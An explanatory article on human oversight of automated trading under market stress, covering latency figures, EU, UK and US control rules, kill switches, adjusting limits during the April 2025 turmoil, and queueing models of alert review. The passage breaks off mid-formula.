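# Human oversight and decision speed in automated trading under market stress

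## What is human oversight of automated trading, and how fast do markets move under stress?

In automated trading, software decides some or all of an order's timing, price, size or venue and sends the order without a person entering it. Human oversight is any arrangement by which people approve, limit, watch, stop or later review what this software does. The fastest trading systems respond to a change in the market within a few millionths of a second, while the people responsible for them need several seconds just to read a warning. This difference in speed matters most under market stress, a period of unusually large price moves, wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and few orders to trade against.

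Most professional trading now fits the definition. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, treats professional trading without algorithms as the exception. The New York Stock Exchange processes 1.2 trillion order messages a day, about three times as many as four years earlier, according to remarks by its president reported in Roytburg's *AI trading is flooding Wall Street* (2025).

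### What the software decides

An execution algorithm carries out a trade that a person has already chosen. If a fund manager wants to sell two million shares, for example, the software splits the order into small pieces and chooses when to send each one, at what price and to which exchange, without anyone looking at the individual pieces. Some versions aim for the day's average price, while others show the market only a small part of the order at a time.

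Market-making software posts a price at which it will buy a security and a slightly higher price at which it will sell, and it earns the difference when others trade against both. It continually resets its prices and quantities, and it can stop quoting altogether. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, which is the ability to trade a given amount quickly without moving the price much. When these firms step back, as some did in the American flash crash of 2010, other traders have less liquidity.

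High-frequency trading is defined more by its speed than by its purpose. Many market makers are high-frequency traders, and so are the firms that try to trade against out-of-date quotes before the market makers who posted them can cancel. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using exchange records that include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which show the losers as well as the winners. It found about one race a minute in each FTSE 100 share. People choose the strategy and its limits beforehand and take no part in individual races.

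Rule-based investment strategies determine what a fund owns. A trend-following fund buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. A risk-parity fund sizes its holdings by how much their prices swing, so it tends to sell when markets become volatile. Such funds can spend hours or days on a trade, and usually hand the order to an execution algorithm. Many funds following similar rules at once is a greater danger than their speed.

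ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if software sets any of the order's terms, even if a trader must authorise the order before it is sent, as some firms require. Software that only points out an opportunity does not count, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. The distinction is also useful for understanding oversight, because a trader can approve an order without having chosen its price, size or timing, and may have little idea why the software chose them.

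### Forms of oversight, by when they act

Oversight begins when a firm approves an algorithm's design, before the algorithm places any orders. The FCA reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money and found that many algorithms needed sign-off from a wide range of business areas. Firms then released them in phases, beginning with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. These steps delay an algorithm's introduction but do not slow its orders. However, approvers can judge an algorithm only under the conditions they think to test. Some firms replayed past periods of stress and added new ones as they occurred, while others ran simulations that the FCA found unsophisticated or too narrow.

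People also set limits in advance. A pre-trade limit is an automatic check on size, price or exposure that an order must pass before it leaves the firm. EU rules require hard blocks, which stop the order and which the trader cannot override. A soft block is a warning that the trader can override. The check runs at machine speed because people chose the threshold beforehand, perhaps months earlier. A soft block lets ordinary orders through at full speed and makes only the unusual ones wait for a person.

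Under approval before action, often called "human in the loop", a person must accept every order or change before it goes ahead. This delays sound and faulty orders alike.

In "human on the loop" oversight, the system trades without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can intervene. The usual tool is a kill switch, which cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Some kill switches also trigger automatically. This form of oversight does not delay sound orders, but any bad orders sent before the person reacts will already have reached the market, and cancelling open orders does not undo completed trades.

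Exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that pause or restrict trading when prices move beyond a set amount. Unlike a firm's own controls, a circuit breaker applies to every participant in the affected market, so no one falls behind a rival by taking time to think.

The last stage of oversight is review after trading. Staff investigate alerts about past trades, and firms under EU rules validate their algorithms every year. This happens too late for staff to recall an order, but it can lead to changes in the next version of the software. Staff can run short of time even when they don't have to keep pace with the market. At some of the firms in the FCA review, a few staff had to work through a large volume of market-abuse alerts.

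### How long each step takes

Latency is the time between an event and the response to it, and there are good measurements of it for machines. *Latency & Performance*, a textbook chapter that draws on Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), reports that the shortest observed time between the German exchange sending market data and receiving an order in response was 2,787 nanoseconds. Exchanges are nearly as fast, even on record days. Intercontinental Exchange twice processed more than a trillion messages in a single day in early 2025, with a median processing time of roughly 30 microseconds, according to a company statement quoted by Khasawneh (2025).

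The figures for human speed are much less certain. The reaction and reading times below are rules of thumb, not measurements of traders. The design approval time is an estimate, because the FCA describes the steps but doesn't say how long they take. The two market moves come from the April 2025 episode described later.

| Step or event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest trading system responds to exchange data | 2.8 microseconds | Measured; *Latency & Performance* |
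| Most common length of a speed race in FTSE 100 shares | 5–10 microseconds | Measured; Aquilina and colleagues |
| Exchange processes a message (median) | About 30 microseconds | Company statement; Khasawneh |
| Person presses a button at an expected signal | About 0.25 seconds | Rule of thumb |
| Person reads a 50-word alert | About 12 seconds | Calculated at 240 words a minute |
| Treasury futures fall on a rumour, 7 April 2025 | Within 5 minutes | Measured; Federal Reserve |
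| The same price recovers | About 15 minutes | Measured; Federal Reserve |
| Several departments approve a new algorithm | Days or longer | Estimate |
| Firm validates its algorithms under EU rules | Every year | Legal requirement; ESMA |

The fastest system could respond almost 90,000 times in succession in the quarter of a second that a person needs to press a button. The quarter-second understates how long a person would need in practice, because people taking that test know that a signal is coming and what to do about it. The 12 seconds for reading an alert also excludes the time needed to work out whether the alert is right.

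People can be fast enough to oversee some trades. A 12-second pause is far too long for a market maker trying to withdraw an outdated quote, but on a quiet day it hardly matters if a pension fund waits that long before placing the first order in an afternoon of selling shares.

### Measuring market stress

Four quantities show most of what changes in a stressed market. Volatility is the size of price moves. Dobrev, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Order Flow Imbalances and Amplification of Price Movements*, a Federal Reserve study, compute it for a day by adding up the squares of the five-minute returns:

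$$\text{Realised volatility} = \sum_i r_i^2$$

where $r_i$ is the return over the $i$-th five-minute interval. Squaring makes falls and rises count alike and gives large moves extra weight.

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best price at which somebody will buy (the bid) and the best at which somebody will sell (the ask). Traders usually express it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, of the midpoint between the two:

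$$\text{Spread} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{ask} - \text{bid}}{\text{midpoint}}$$

Order-book depth is the quantity waiting to trade at or near the best prices. Message traffic, the last of the four measures, is the number of orders, changes and cancellations reaching an exchange, and an overseer can use it to gauge how much there is to watch. Liberty Street Economics, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, adds price impact, which is how far a trade moves the price.

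Spreads, and with them the cost of executing an order, can change within minutes. *Warp speed price moves* (2026), a study of company earnings announcements, found that the median spread rose from 5 basis points at the 4 p.m. close to 60 at the announcement, typically five minutes later, and then fell to 30 within 10 to 20 minutes. News explains only part of the rise, since after-hours spreads average about seven times those of the regular session.

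The morning of Monday 7 April 2025 is a well-documented case of how fast a whole market can move under stress. The United States had announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, and traders were already nervous. Shortly after 10 a.m. a rumour spread that the government would pause the tariffs, and officials denied it within minutes. Dobrev and colleagues measured the effect on futures contracts for ten-year US government bonds, which are among the most heavily traded instruments in the world. Between 10:10 and 10:20, volume was nearly ten times its usual level for that time of day. Sales exceeded purchases by more than $2 billion, and the imbalance then faded over about ten minutes as traders took in the denial. Second-by-second prices on the Federal Reserve's data page for the study (2025) show a steep fall within five minutes and a gradual recovery over about 15.

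Two days later the government actually announced a pause. Volume jumped by a similar multiple and depth was similarly low, but prices moved far less. Dobrev and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance of orders. On 9 April buying and selling alternated, and the imbalance never passed $1 billion. Two events are too few to support a general theory, but they suggest that heavy volume alone is a poor warning sign, since someone watching only volume would have seen much the same thing on both days.

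Share-index futures also came under strain. According to CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth*, volume in the main S&P 500 futures contract on 7 April was 99% above its first-quarter average. Mid-morning depth was 68% lower than a week earlier, and the average spread for the week rose from 0.4 to 1 basis point. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* reports a steeper fall in depth, partly because it counts more price levels and measures the worst moment of the episode, whereas CME averages over a week.

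How bad this was depends on the measure. CME Group argues that depth exaggerates the problem, because market makers replace their quotes faster in a busy market and a thin order book can still absorb a lot of trading. CME runs the exchange and has an interest in that conclusion, but its figures partly support it, since people could still trade, though at about two and a half times the earlier cost. Trading $59 million of the contract within one second at the market's opening cost about 2.1 basis points (roughly $12,000) in mid-March and 5.4 basis points (roughly $32,000) in the week of 7 April.

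Message traffic also rose. MEMX, a fairly small American exchange operator, reports in *Volume and message traffic spike in wake of tariff announcement* (2025) that its options exchange handled a record 15.5 billion messages on 9 April. That averages around 660,000 a second over a trading day of six and a half hours. A person can only watch a summary of such a stream, so software selects what the overseer sees.

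Dyer and Fleming (2026) found in *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* that the strain in government bonds eased soon after the partial tariff rollback. But days of similar stress recur. On 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, according to Kawa (2026) in *I told you so*.

### Wrong orders, and missed or late ones

Oversight exists to prevent wrong orders, which are orders that should not have been sent, such as one with a misplaced decimal point, a purchase repeated a thousand times, or a trade based on a broken data feed. An order can lose money without being wrong, since sound decisions often lose money. The opposite error is a missed or late order, which is a sound order that a check blocked or delayed. A fund that cannot sell while prices fall, or a market maker that cannot update its quotes, suffers a loss even though no faulty trade took place.

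Automated checks detect whether an order looks unusual, not whether it is wrong, so reducing the number of wrong orders missed tends to increase the number of sound ones flagged. Suppose a firm sends 10,000 orders, 10 of them wrong, and its soft block catches 9 of the wrong ones but also flags 1% of the sound ones. The block then holds up about 100 sound orders to stop 9 wrong ones. At 12 seconds an alert, a single reviewer needs about 22 minutes just to read them all. Loosening the threshold would shorten the queue but let more wrong orders through.

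Market stress makes it harder to separate wrong orders from sound ones, because sound orders start to look unusual. If the same block flags 5% of the sound orders, the reviewer has to read about 500 of them along with the 9 wrong ones, which takes an hour and 40 minutes. Fixed limits can also block sound orders while letting through more damaging mistakes. A rule against selling more than 3% below the previous day's close catches typing errors in a calm week, but by the close on 5 November 2026 it would have blocked ordinary sales of an S&P 500 fund at the market price. (Limits tied to a more recent price have less of this problem.) A cap on order size that was safe in March 2025 allowed a mistake to move the price more than twice as far in April.

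A check with better information, such as one that detects a frozen price feed, can let through fewer wrong orders and also block fewer sound ones. But firms have to set their thresholds without good figures on either error. The public evidence is mostly about wrong orders, because these result in trades, losses and sometimes an official investigation, whereas a blocked sound order is recorded in a firm's private log. No public dataset compares error rates for the same trading systems with and without oversight through a period of stress.

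The bond market of April 2025 shows how hard it can be to judge, at the time, whether to approve a trade quickly or wait. In a hypothetical case, software sells bond futures on news of a tariff pause, and a supervisor must approve each sale. On 7 April, a supervisor who approved the order after three minutes would have sold into a falling market, close to the worst price of the morning. One who held it for 15 minutes would have learned that the news was false and cancelled it. On 9 April the news was true, so the same wait would only have delayed a sound order.

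## Which controls must a trading firm have, and which of them wait for a person?

Regulators require a trading firm to check every order automatically, watch its algorithms while they trade, and review its controls once a year. British and EU rules also require a kill switch. Hardly any of these controls make an ordinary order wait for a person. People mostly give their approval earlier, when the firm introduces or changes an algorithm. This causes few problems in calm markets, but it can leave a firm trading through a crisis with limits that its staff set for quieter conditions.

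### The rules and whom they bind

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It binds brokers that connect directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through the connection. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to keep the financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot leave them to a customer. The eCFR's *Title 17 Commodity and Securities Exchanges* still listed the rule in July 2026. For guidance, the *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, still refers firms to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014).

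The European Union's equivalent, known in the industry as RTS 6, covers much more of an algorithm's life cycle. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the Union, and the British text is in the FCA's handbook under its original title, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The current British wording of the article on annual reviews dates from October 2025.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also supervises British banks and the largest investment firms. Its statement SS5/18 (PRA, 2018) sets out what it expects of their algorithmic trading, including trading in unregulated instruments such as spot foreign exchange.

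The newest guidance is ESMA's briefing of February 2026. Its advice on pre-trade controls came out of a joint review by European regulators after a mistaken Citigroup order set off a flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding, but national regulators can act on it. In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the Dutch regulator AFM told firms to build the briefing into their risk management and said it would ask some of them for their annual validation reports in the third quarter.

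The EU's AI Act adds little to this. Its duty of human oversight applies to systems it classes as high-risk, and ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside that class. The list of high-risk uses is open to review every year, so this could change. An AI system that deals directly with people may have to disclose that it is an AI, but disclosure doesn't delay orders. For now, the requirement for people to oversee AI trading systems in the EU comes from RTS 6, which treats AI like any other algorithm.

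### Before the first order

Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm away from its live systems before letting it trade. The tests must show that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows each exchange's rules and keeps working in a stressed market. The firm also runs conformance tests, which check that the algorithm reads an exchange's data correctly and that the exchange handles the algorithm's orders as the firm expects. Someone designated by senior management then authorises the release.

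The PRA expects more people to take part, including testers, who must not have worked on the code. The trading desk, risk management and the other control departments each sign off the risks in their own area, under both normal and severe but plausible conditions. Even a regional variant of an approved algorithm counts as new. Neither RTS 6 nor SS5/18 specifies how long these steps should take. The departments can work in parallel, but the algorithm can't be released until all of them have signed off.

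Before release, the firm must also cap how many securities the algorithm trades and on how many exchanges, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. Staff can therefore start it on one exchange with small positions and raise the caps as it proves reliable. Many firms in the FCA's 2025 review moved existing algorithms into new markets, and they reviewed even long-established algorithms in the same way as new ones.

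Rule 15c3-5 has no equivalent approval step. It regulates how orders leave a broker, regardless of how they were generated. FINRA refers firms to separate guidance from 2015 on supervising algorithmic strategies.

### How a pre-trade limit works

A pre-trade limit compares an order with numbers that the firm has stored in advance. RTS 6 requires limits on an order's price (known as a price collar), its value, its volume and the number of messages the firm sends. In simplified form, an order passes if

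$$|p - p_{\text{ref}}| \le c\,p_{\text{ref}}, \qquad q \le Q, \qquad pq \le V, \qquad n \le N$$

where $p$ is the order's price, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference price such as the last trade, and $c$ is the width of the collar. The quantity is $q$, and $Q$ and $V$ are the largest quantity and value that the firm allows. The number of messages sent in the current interval is $n$, and $N$ is its cap.

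Suppose a share trades at $50 and the firm sets a collar of 2%, a maximum of 5,000 shares and a maximum value of $250,000. An order to sell 2,000 shares at $49.80 passes. If a fault changes the price to $4.98, the collar stops the order. If a fault adds a zero to the quantity, the order becomes 20,000 shares worth $996,000, which exceeds both the share limit and the value limit.

A loop that sends the same 2,000-share order 500 times is harder to catch, because each order looks fine by itself. RTS 6 therefore requires an execution throttle too, which counts how many times a strategy has run and disables it after a preset number. American brokers must reject apparent duplicate orders and any order that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital threshold. ESMA expects firms to apply their size limits both to a whole order and to the slices an execution algorithm divides it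 into, because a slicing error can produce thousands of small orders that add up to far too much.

RTS 6 requires a firm to count each order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order, because a total that lags by even one second could let a fast algorithm far exceed a limit. For the same reason, the PRA expects firms to measure the delays between the parts of a trading system and make sure those delays don't stop the risk controls from working.

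The checks themselves take very little time. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* gives a latency of less than half a microsecond for a product that checks quantity, value and price on orders for the London Stock Exchange. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA* gives less than 60 nanoseconds for a later version built for the American exchange CME. These figures describe a vendor's own products and don't come from independent tests. Taken at face value, half a microsecond is 5–10% of the duration of a typical speed race in FTSE 100 shares, which could be enough to lose a close race, and 60 nanoseconds is around 1%.

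The products are this fast because they run on chips configured for a single task, and that task is only a few comparisons. When such hardware was fairly new, Flanagan (2012), in *Using Hardware to Speed Up Pre-Trade Risk Checks*, quoted an executive at one supplier who said that having to choose between speed and risk was "a thing of the past". That seems about right for the arithmetic, but the hardware doesn't help with an order that fails the check, because somebody then has to decide what to do with it.

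### When a limit stops an order

If an order triggers a soft block, the trader can release it. ESMA recommends that this take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, so that traders don't dismiss warnings by reflex. FINRA describes good practice as giving traders written steps to follow, recording why they released the order, and having a separate supervisor check the reasons afterwards. Retyping the details and recording the reason can both add to the 12 seconds or so it takes to read an alert, but the supervisor's check comes too late to delay the order.

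A hard block is much slower to get past. Under ESMA's guidance, traders must not get around one by splitting the order. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management department must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

This is the closest the rules come to approval before action for a single order, and they set no deadline for it. A pension fund can probably wait while two people confer, but for a market maker a hard block is in practice a final refusal.

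The execution throttle stops the strategy at machine speed, but it also depends on a person, because the strategy stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Sound orders the strategy would have sent in the meantime never reach the market.

### Monitoring and the kill switch

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor its trading in real time. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, nor an IT department that has no power to challenge a trader. Exchanges and regulators must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and firms must test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

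Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. A parallel regulation sets the same limit for exchanges, and its recitals explain that alerts should come as close to instantly as technology allows. Five seconds is a long time for modern trading software, and many systems can presumably do better. No such limit applies to the people who receive the alert. Under RTS 6, they should respond "in a timely manner" and act as soon as possible.

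If an alert takes the full five seconds and the trader needs 12 more to read it, 17 seconds pass before anyone can make a decision. An algorithm sending 50 orders a second will have sent another 850 by then. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable defence against an algorithm that slowly builds up too large a position, but the firm depends on its automatic limits to stop a fast loop. Working out what has gone wrong can take much longer than reading the alert, as it did at Knight Capital in 2012.

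The kill switch is the monitoring staff's strongest tool. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. Without this information, staff trying to stop one faulty algorithm might have to cancel all of the firm's orders.

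Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already gone through. Suppose a market maker has just bought $5 million of shares and is selling index futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. If somebody presses the kill switch before the futures orders trade, those orders are cancelled and the firm is left holding the shares without protection. A 4% fall in the market would then cost the firm about $200,000 if its shares fell in line with the index. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have other arrangements for managing their open orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

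The rules let the firm choose who may press the kill switch. RTS 6 requires a policy on its use, and the PRA expects a named owner, both manual and automatic versions, and regular tests that include how fast the procedure works. The firm must decide beforehand what will happen to outstanding orders, and write down what it will consider when deciding whether to stop or restart. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't mention kill switches.

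Under SS5/18, restarting an algorithm always requires a person, and the firm's procedure must identify who has the authority. An automatic kill switch can stop an algorithm in microseconds. If it triggers because a volatile market looks like a malfunction, every sound order from that algorithm is missed or late until somebody has investigated and is willing to take responsibility for switching it back on.

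### After the trade, and once a year

Post-trade checks are meant to catch problems that no single order reveals. Under RTS 6, a firm must continuously assess its exposure and compare its own trading logs with the records of its exchanges and brokers, in real time if those records arrive in real time. A mismatch may mean that the firm holds positions it doesn't know about. If a check triggers, staff may adjust the algorithm or shut it down. The American rule requires surveillance staff to receive reports of completed trades immediately. RTS 6 allows alerts about possible market manipulation to arrive later, at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if people have to do part of the work.

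The annual review has more layers of human approval than any other step. The risk management function writes a validation report, the internal audit department examines it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. In the United States, the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with Rule 15c3-5.

The RTS 6 review includes a stress test in which the firm checks that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trading from the past six months. Both of these compulsory tests concern quantity, so a system can pass them and still have a price collar that rejects every sound order when prices jump. Testing how the algorithm copes with unusual prices falls under the wider duty to test it for stressed conditions, which gives firms much more freedom over what to simulate.

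The best public evidence on how firms carry out these duties is the FCA's August 2025 review of ten principal trading firms, a mix of large, medium and small. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met firms to examine particular areas.

It judged that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. Most of the weaknesses concerned the people overseeing the controls. Some firms had not properly recorded who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. At other firms, compliance staff knew the technology very well and challenged the developers before release. Requiring approval from a department that doesn't understand an algorithm can delay its release without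 making it safer.

Stress simulations varied just as widely, and at some firms they were too narrow. Some firms had no written testing procedure, and those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had used attestations with two firms to make sure they made progress.

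The FCA worked largely from the firms' own documents and did not measure delays or error rates. Its verdict of "adequate" is therefore good evidence that the controls existed and were sensibly designed, but weaker evidence of how they perform under market stress. ESMA now expects firms to record at least how often each limit triggers. These counts would show how many orders the limits stop, but not which of those orders were sound.

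### Which duties delay orders, and which delay changes

| Step | Rule or guidance | Who acts | Deadline | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval | RTS 6, Articles 5–7; PRA | Testers, control departments, designated approver | None | The new algorithm or major update |
| Staged release | RTS 6, Article 8 | Staff who set and raise the caps | None | Full-scale trading |
| Pre-trade limits | Rule 15c3-5; RTS 6, Article 15 | Software | None | Every order, for under a microsecond on the fastest hardware |
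| Soft-block override | ESMA; FINRA | Trader | None | The flagged order |
| Hard-block exception | RTS 6, Article 15 | Risk management and a designated person | None | The blocked order |
| Restart after a throttle | RTS 6, Article 15 | Designated member of staff | None | All further orders from the strategy |
| Real-time monitoring | RTS 6, Article 16 | Trader and independent risk staff | Five seconds for the alert, none for the response | Nothing, unless staff intervene |
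| Kill switch | RTS 6, Article 12; PRA | Person or software stops trading; a person restarts it | Immediate cancellation, none for the restart | All further orders that the switch covers |
| Post-trade checks | Rule 15c3-5; RTS 6, Article 17 | Software, traders and risk staff | Continuous | Nothing, unless staff intervene |
| Material change to a live system | RTS 6, Article 11 | Designated reviewer | None | The change |
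| Annual review | Rule 15c3-5; RTS 6, Article 9 | Risk management, audit, senior management | Once a year | Nothing directly |

An order waits for a person only after something has stopped it or its algorithm. On a normal day this affects a small share of orders, and the rest go out in microseconds.

A delay in changing a limit or a model is harder to notice, because the algorithm keeps trading on the old settings while staff decide. If the market hasn't changed much, the old settings are nearly as good as the new ones, and the delay does little harm. In a stressed market, the old settings may block sound orders or let wrong ones through during the delay.

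### Changing a limit while the market moves

A price collar shows how quickly a good limit can become a bad one. Suppose the collar rejects any order priced more than 1% away from the market price of five minutes ago, and a sound order is always priced at the current market. The collar then rejects a sound order whenever the price has moved by more than 1% in those five minutes. If price changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of sound orders that it rejects is

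$$2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $c$ is the 1% width of the collar. With a standard deviation of 0.25%, the collar rejects about one sound order in 16,000. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.5%, it rejects one in 22, and if it doubles again, nearly one in three. Real price changes include more extreme moves than a normal distribution does, so the figure for calm markets is too low, but the pattern holds. A collar that almost never interferes in calm markets can become a serious obstacle after volatility has doubled only once or twice.

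A collar around the last trade rejects far fewer sound orders because it moves with the market, but the firm's own faulty orders can move it too. If a faulty algorithm is pushing the price down with a stream of sales, each new sale is close to the last trade and passes. FINRA therefore suggests also comparing the slices of a large order with the price when the first slice went out, which shows how far the whole order has moved the market. Its report also recommends having substitute data ready in case the usual reference price is missing. One substitute it mentions is the previous day's close, which may be badly out of date on the kind of day when data feeds fail.

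In a volatile market, some limits may need to loosen while others tighten. A price collar has to be wider to let sound orders through, but the cap on order size may have to come down, since the same mistake does more damage in a thin market. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as changes in price and liquidity alter the effect of their orders. So a supervisor can't simply loosen every limit in a crisis and tighten them all again afterwards.

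How long an adjustment takes depends on how much of it people have approved beforehand. The fastest method is a formula, such as a collar set at four times recent volatility. People approve the formula once, and software updates the collar as the market moves. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, for firms to measure the effect of their orders during the day and update their limits accordingly. But a faulty algorithm can itself create volatility, and a simple formula would respond by widening the collar.

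A firm can also approve a range of settings for a control. The PRA expects firms to keep an inventory that lists each control's current setting, any other values that staff can choose without further authorisation, and who may change it. If the approved range for a collar is 1–3%, a risk manager can widen the collar from 1% to 2% as soon as they decide to and enter the number, but they need someone else's permission to widen it to 4%.

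The slowest method is to treat the adjustment as a material change to the system. A designated person then has to review it before it goes live, although RTS 6 lets the depth of the review vary with the size of the change. ESMA wants the risk and compliance departments to take part in any revision of a hard block. It also says a firm should consider retesting an algorithm after changes such as new thresholds, altered kill-switch logic or a retrained machine-learning model. If a firm retrains a model on data from the first days of a crisis, testing may therefore take up much of the time in which the new model would have been useful. At some of the firms in the FCA review, a senior manager had to approve every change to an algorithm, however small.

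Suppose a firm's price collar began rejecting sound orders at 10:12 on 7 April 2025, during the false rumour about tariffs, and its trading, risk and compliance staff needed half an hour to agree on a wider one. (The half hour is an assumption, since neither the rules nor the FCA review gives a figure.) The price of Treasury futures recovered in about 15 minutes, so the firm would have widened the collar after the episode was over. But trading in S&P 500 futures stayed expensive for the whole week, so a half-hour delay would hardly have mattered there. A retest lasting several days would have been too slow for either market.

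There are good reasons not to make changes too easy. A trader who is losing money has the strongest motive to loosen a limit and is probably the worst person to judge whether the limit or the trade is wrong. Firms can also evade slow approval by splitting one large change into several small ones that each get a lighter test, and the PRA specifically expects them to prevent this. ESMA worries that, even without any intent to evade approval, many minor recalibrations can add up to an algorithm that behaves quite differently from the one the firm tested.

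Firms often compromise by raising a limit temporarily. Staff request a higher limit for the day, somebody approves it and records the reason, and the limit later returns to its original value. FINRA found that some firms had no adequate procedure for getting approval before changing a credit or capital threshold during the day, or for recording the reason. Others did not make sure that a temporary limit was reset, so an increase meant for one volatile afternoon could still be in place weeks later, when it might let a faulty algorithm exceed the original limit.

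## When does human review delay a trade, and when does the delay cost more than it saves?

A person can't rule on a flagged order until an alert appears, and the ruling has no effect until software carries it out. The delay is the sum of the steps in between:

$$T = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{attention}} + T_{\text{diagnosis}} + T_{\text{authority}} + T_{\text{execution}}$$

The delay has five stages. Detection lasts until an alert appears on a screen, attention until somebody turns to it, and diagnosis until that person understands what has happened. Authority is the time it takes to get a decision from someone entitled to make it, and execution is the time from that decision to the trade or cancellation.

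### How stress lengthens each stage

A pre-trade limit detects a bad order at once, but staff who monitor trading have to notice a pattern, and volatility hides patterns. Suppose a faulty algorithm pushes a price down at a steady rate $d$ while the price also wanders at random. After a time $t$ the push has moved the price by $dt$, and the random movement is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical move over one unit of time. The push is $k$ times as large as the random movement only once

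$$t \ge \left(\frac{k\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

Doubling the volatility quadruples the time it takes to detect an algorithm's fault from the price. Staff can largely avoid this delay by comparing the algorithm's orders with the ones it should have sent.

The attention stage gets longer because many alerts arrive at once. Greenwich Associates (2020), citing Nasdaq data, reported that trade-surveillance alerts at many firms rose by more than 600% between January and March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. Global Trading's *The Challenges of Surveillance Technology* gives a rise of 874% for a sample of firms in the Americas. *Home trading triggers bank 'black hole' surveillance alerts* (Jones, 2020) reports that false alerts at one global bank rose from 5,000 on a normal day to more than 35,000 on a single day in March. Staff normally reviewed alerts on the day they appeared, but some alerts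 now waited two to three weeks. These staff, many of whom had just started working from home, were checking completed trades for market abuse, so the backlog did not hold up any orders. Comparable public counts for pre-trade warnings are hard to find, but volatile prices trigger both kinds of alert.

When people have too much to monitor, they choose what to watch. Corwin and Coughenour (2008), in *Limited Attention and the Allocation of Effort in Securities Trading*, studied specialists at the New York Stock Exchange, who made markets by hand in an assigned list of stocks. When activity rose, the specialists concentrated on their busiest stocks, and trading costs rose in the others. A supervisor watching a dozen algorithms would probably also focus on the busiest ones and could miss a fault in a quiet market.

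Diagnosis takes longer when the evidence is ambiguous. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites psychological research that puts the limit of working memory at about four items, beyond which thinking breaks down instead of slowing. On the morning of 7 April 2025, a supervisor had to consider a rumour, a falling price, a thin order book and an official denial, in addition to the firm's own position.

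Someone who understands the problem may still lack permission to act. Deloitte describes supervisors during the 2020 turmoil who had to sort through unusually many alerts while also pre-approving trades, reviewing operational reports and closing the day's trading books. Several desks may need the same supervisor at once. The FCA found that some firms' inventories of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate each one, so staff could lose time finding the right person.

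A small order executes nearly instantly, but a large one takes longer in a thin market. When depth falls by 68%, as it did in S&P 500 futures that April, a trader needs about three times as many slices to keep each one the same share of the waiting orders.

### A queue with one reviewer

The attention stage works like a queue. Suppose one reviewer clears 60 alerts an hour. If alerts arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the reviewer clears them at a rate $\mu$, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

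$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

At 30 alerts an hour, this is 1/30 of an hour, or 2 minutes. It rises to 4 minutes at 45 alerts an hour, 10 minutes at 54, and 20 minutes at 57. The reviewer works at the same speed throughout but has less and less spare time to catch up after a run of alerts.

When more than 60 alerts arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies. If the queue starts empty and alerts arrive at 120 an hour for half an hour, 60 come in and the reviewer clears 30, leaving a backlog of 30. The last alert in it waits half an hour. Clearing the backlog takes another hour if arrivals then drop to 30 an hour, but ten hours if they drop only to 57.

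The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, that a single reviewer takes them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, so they vary widely around their one-minute average. The result is a long-run average, and at 57 alerts an hour, a queue that starts the day empty takes hours to approach it.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who check the output of AI systems. The mean wait before a review begins is

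$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1 + c^2}{2} \times m$$

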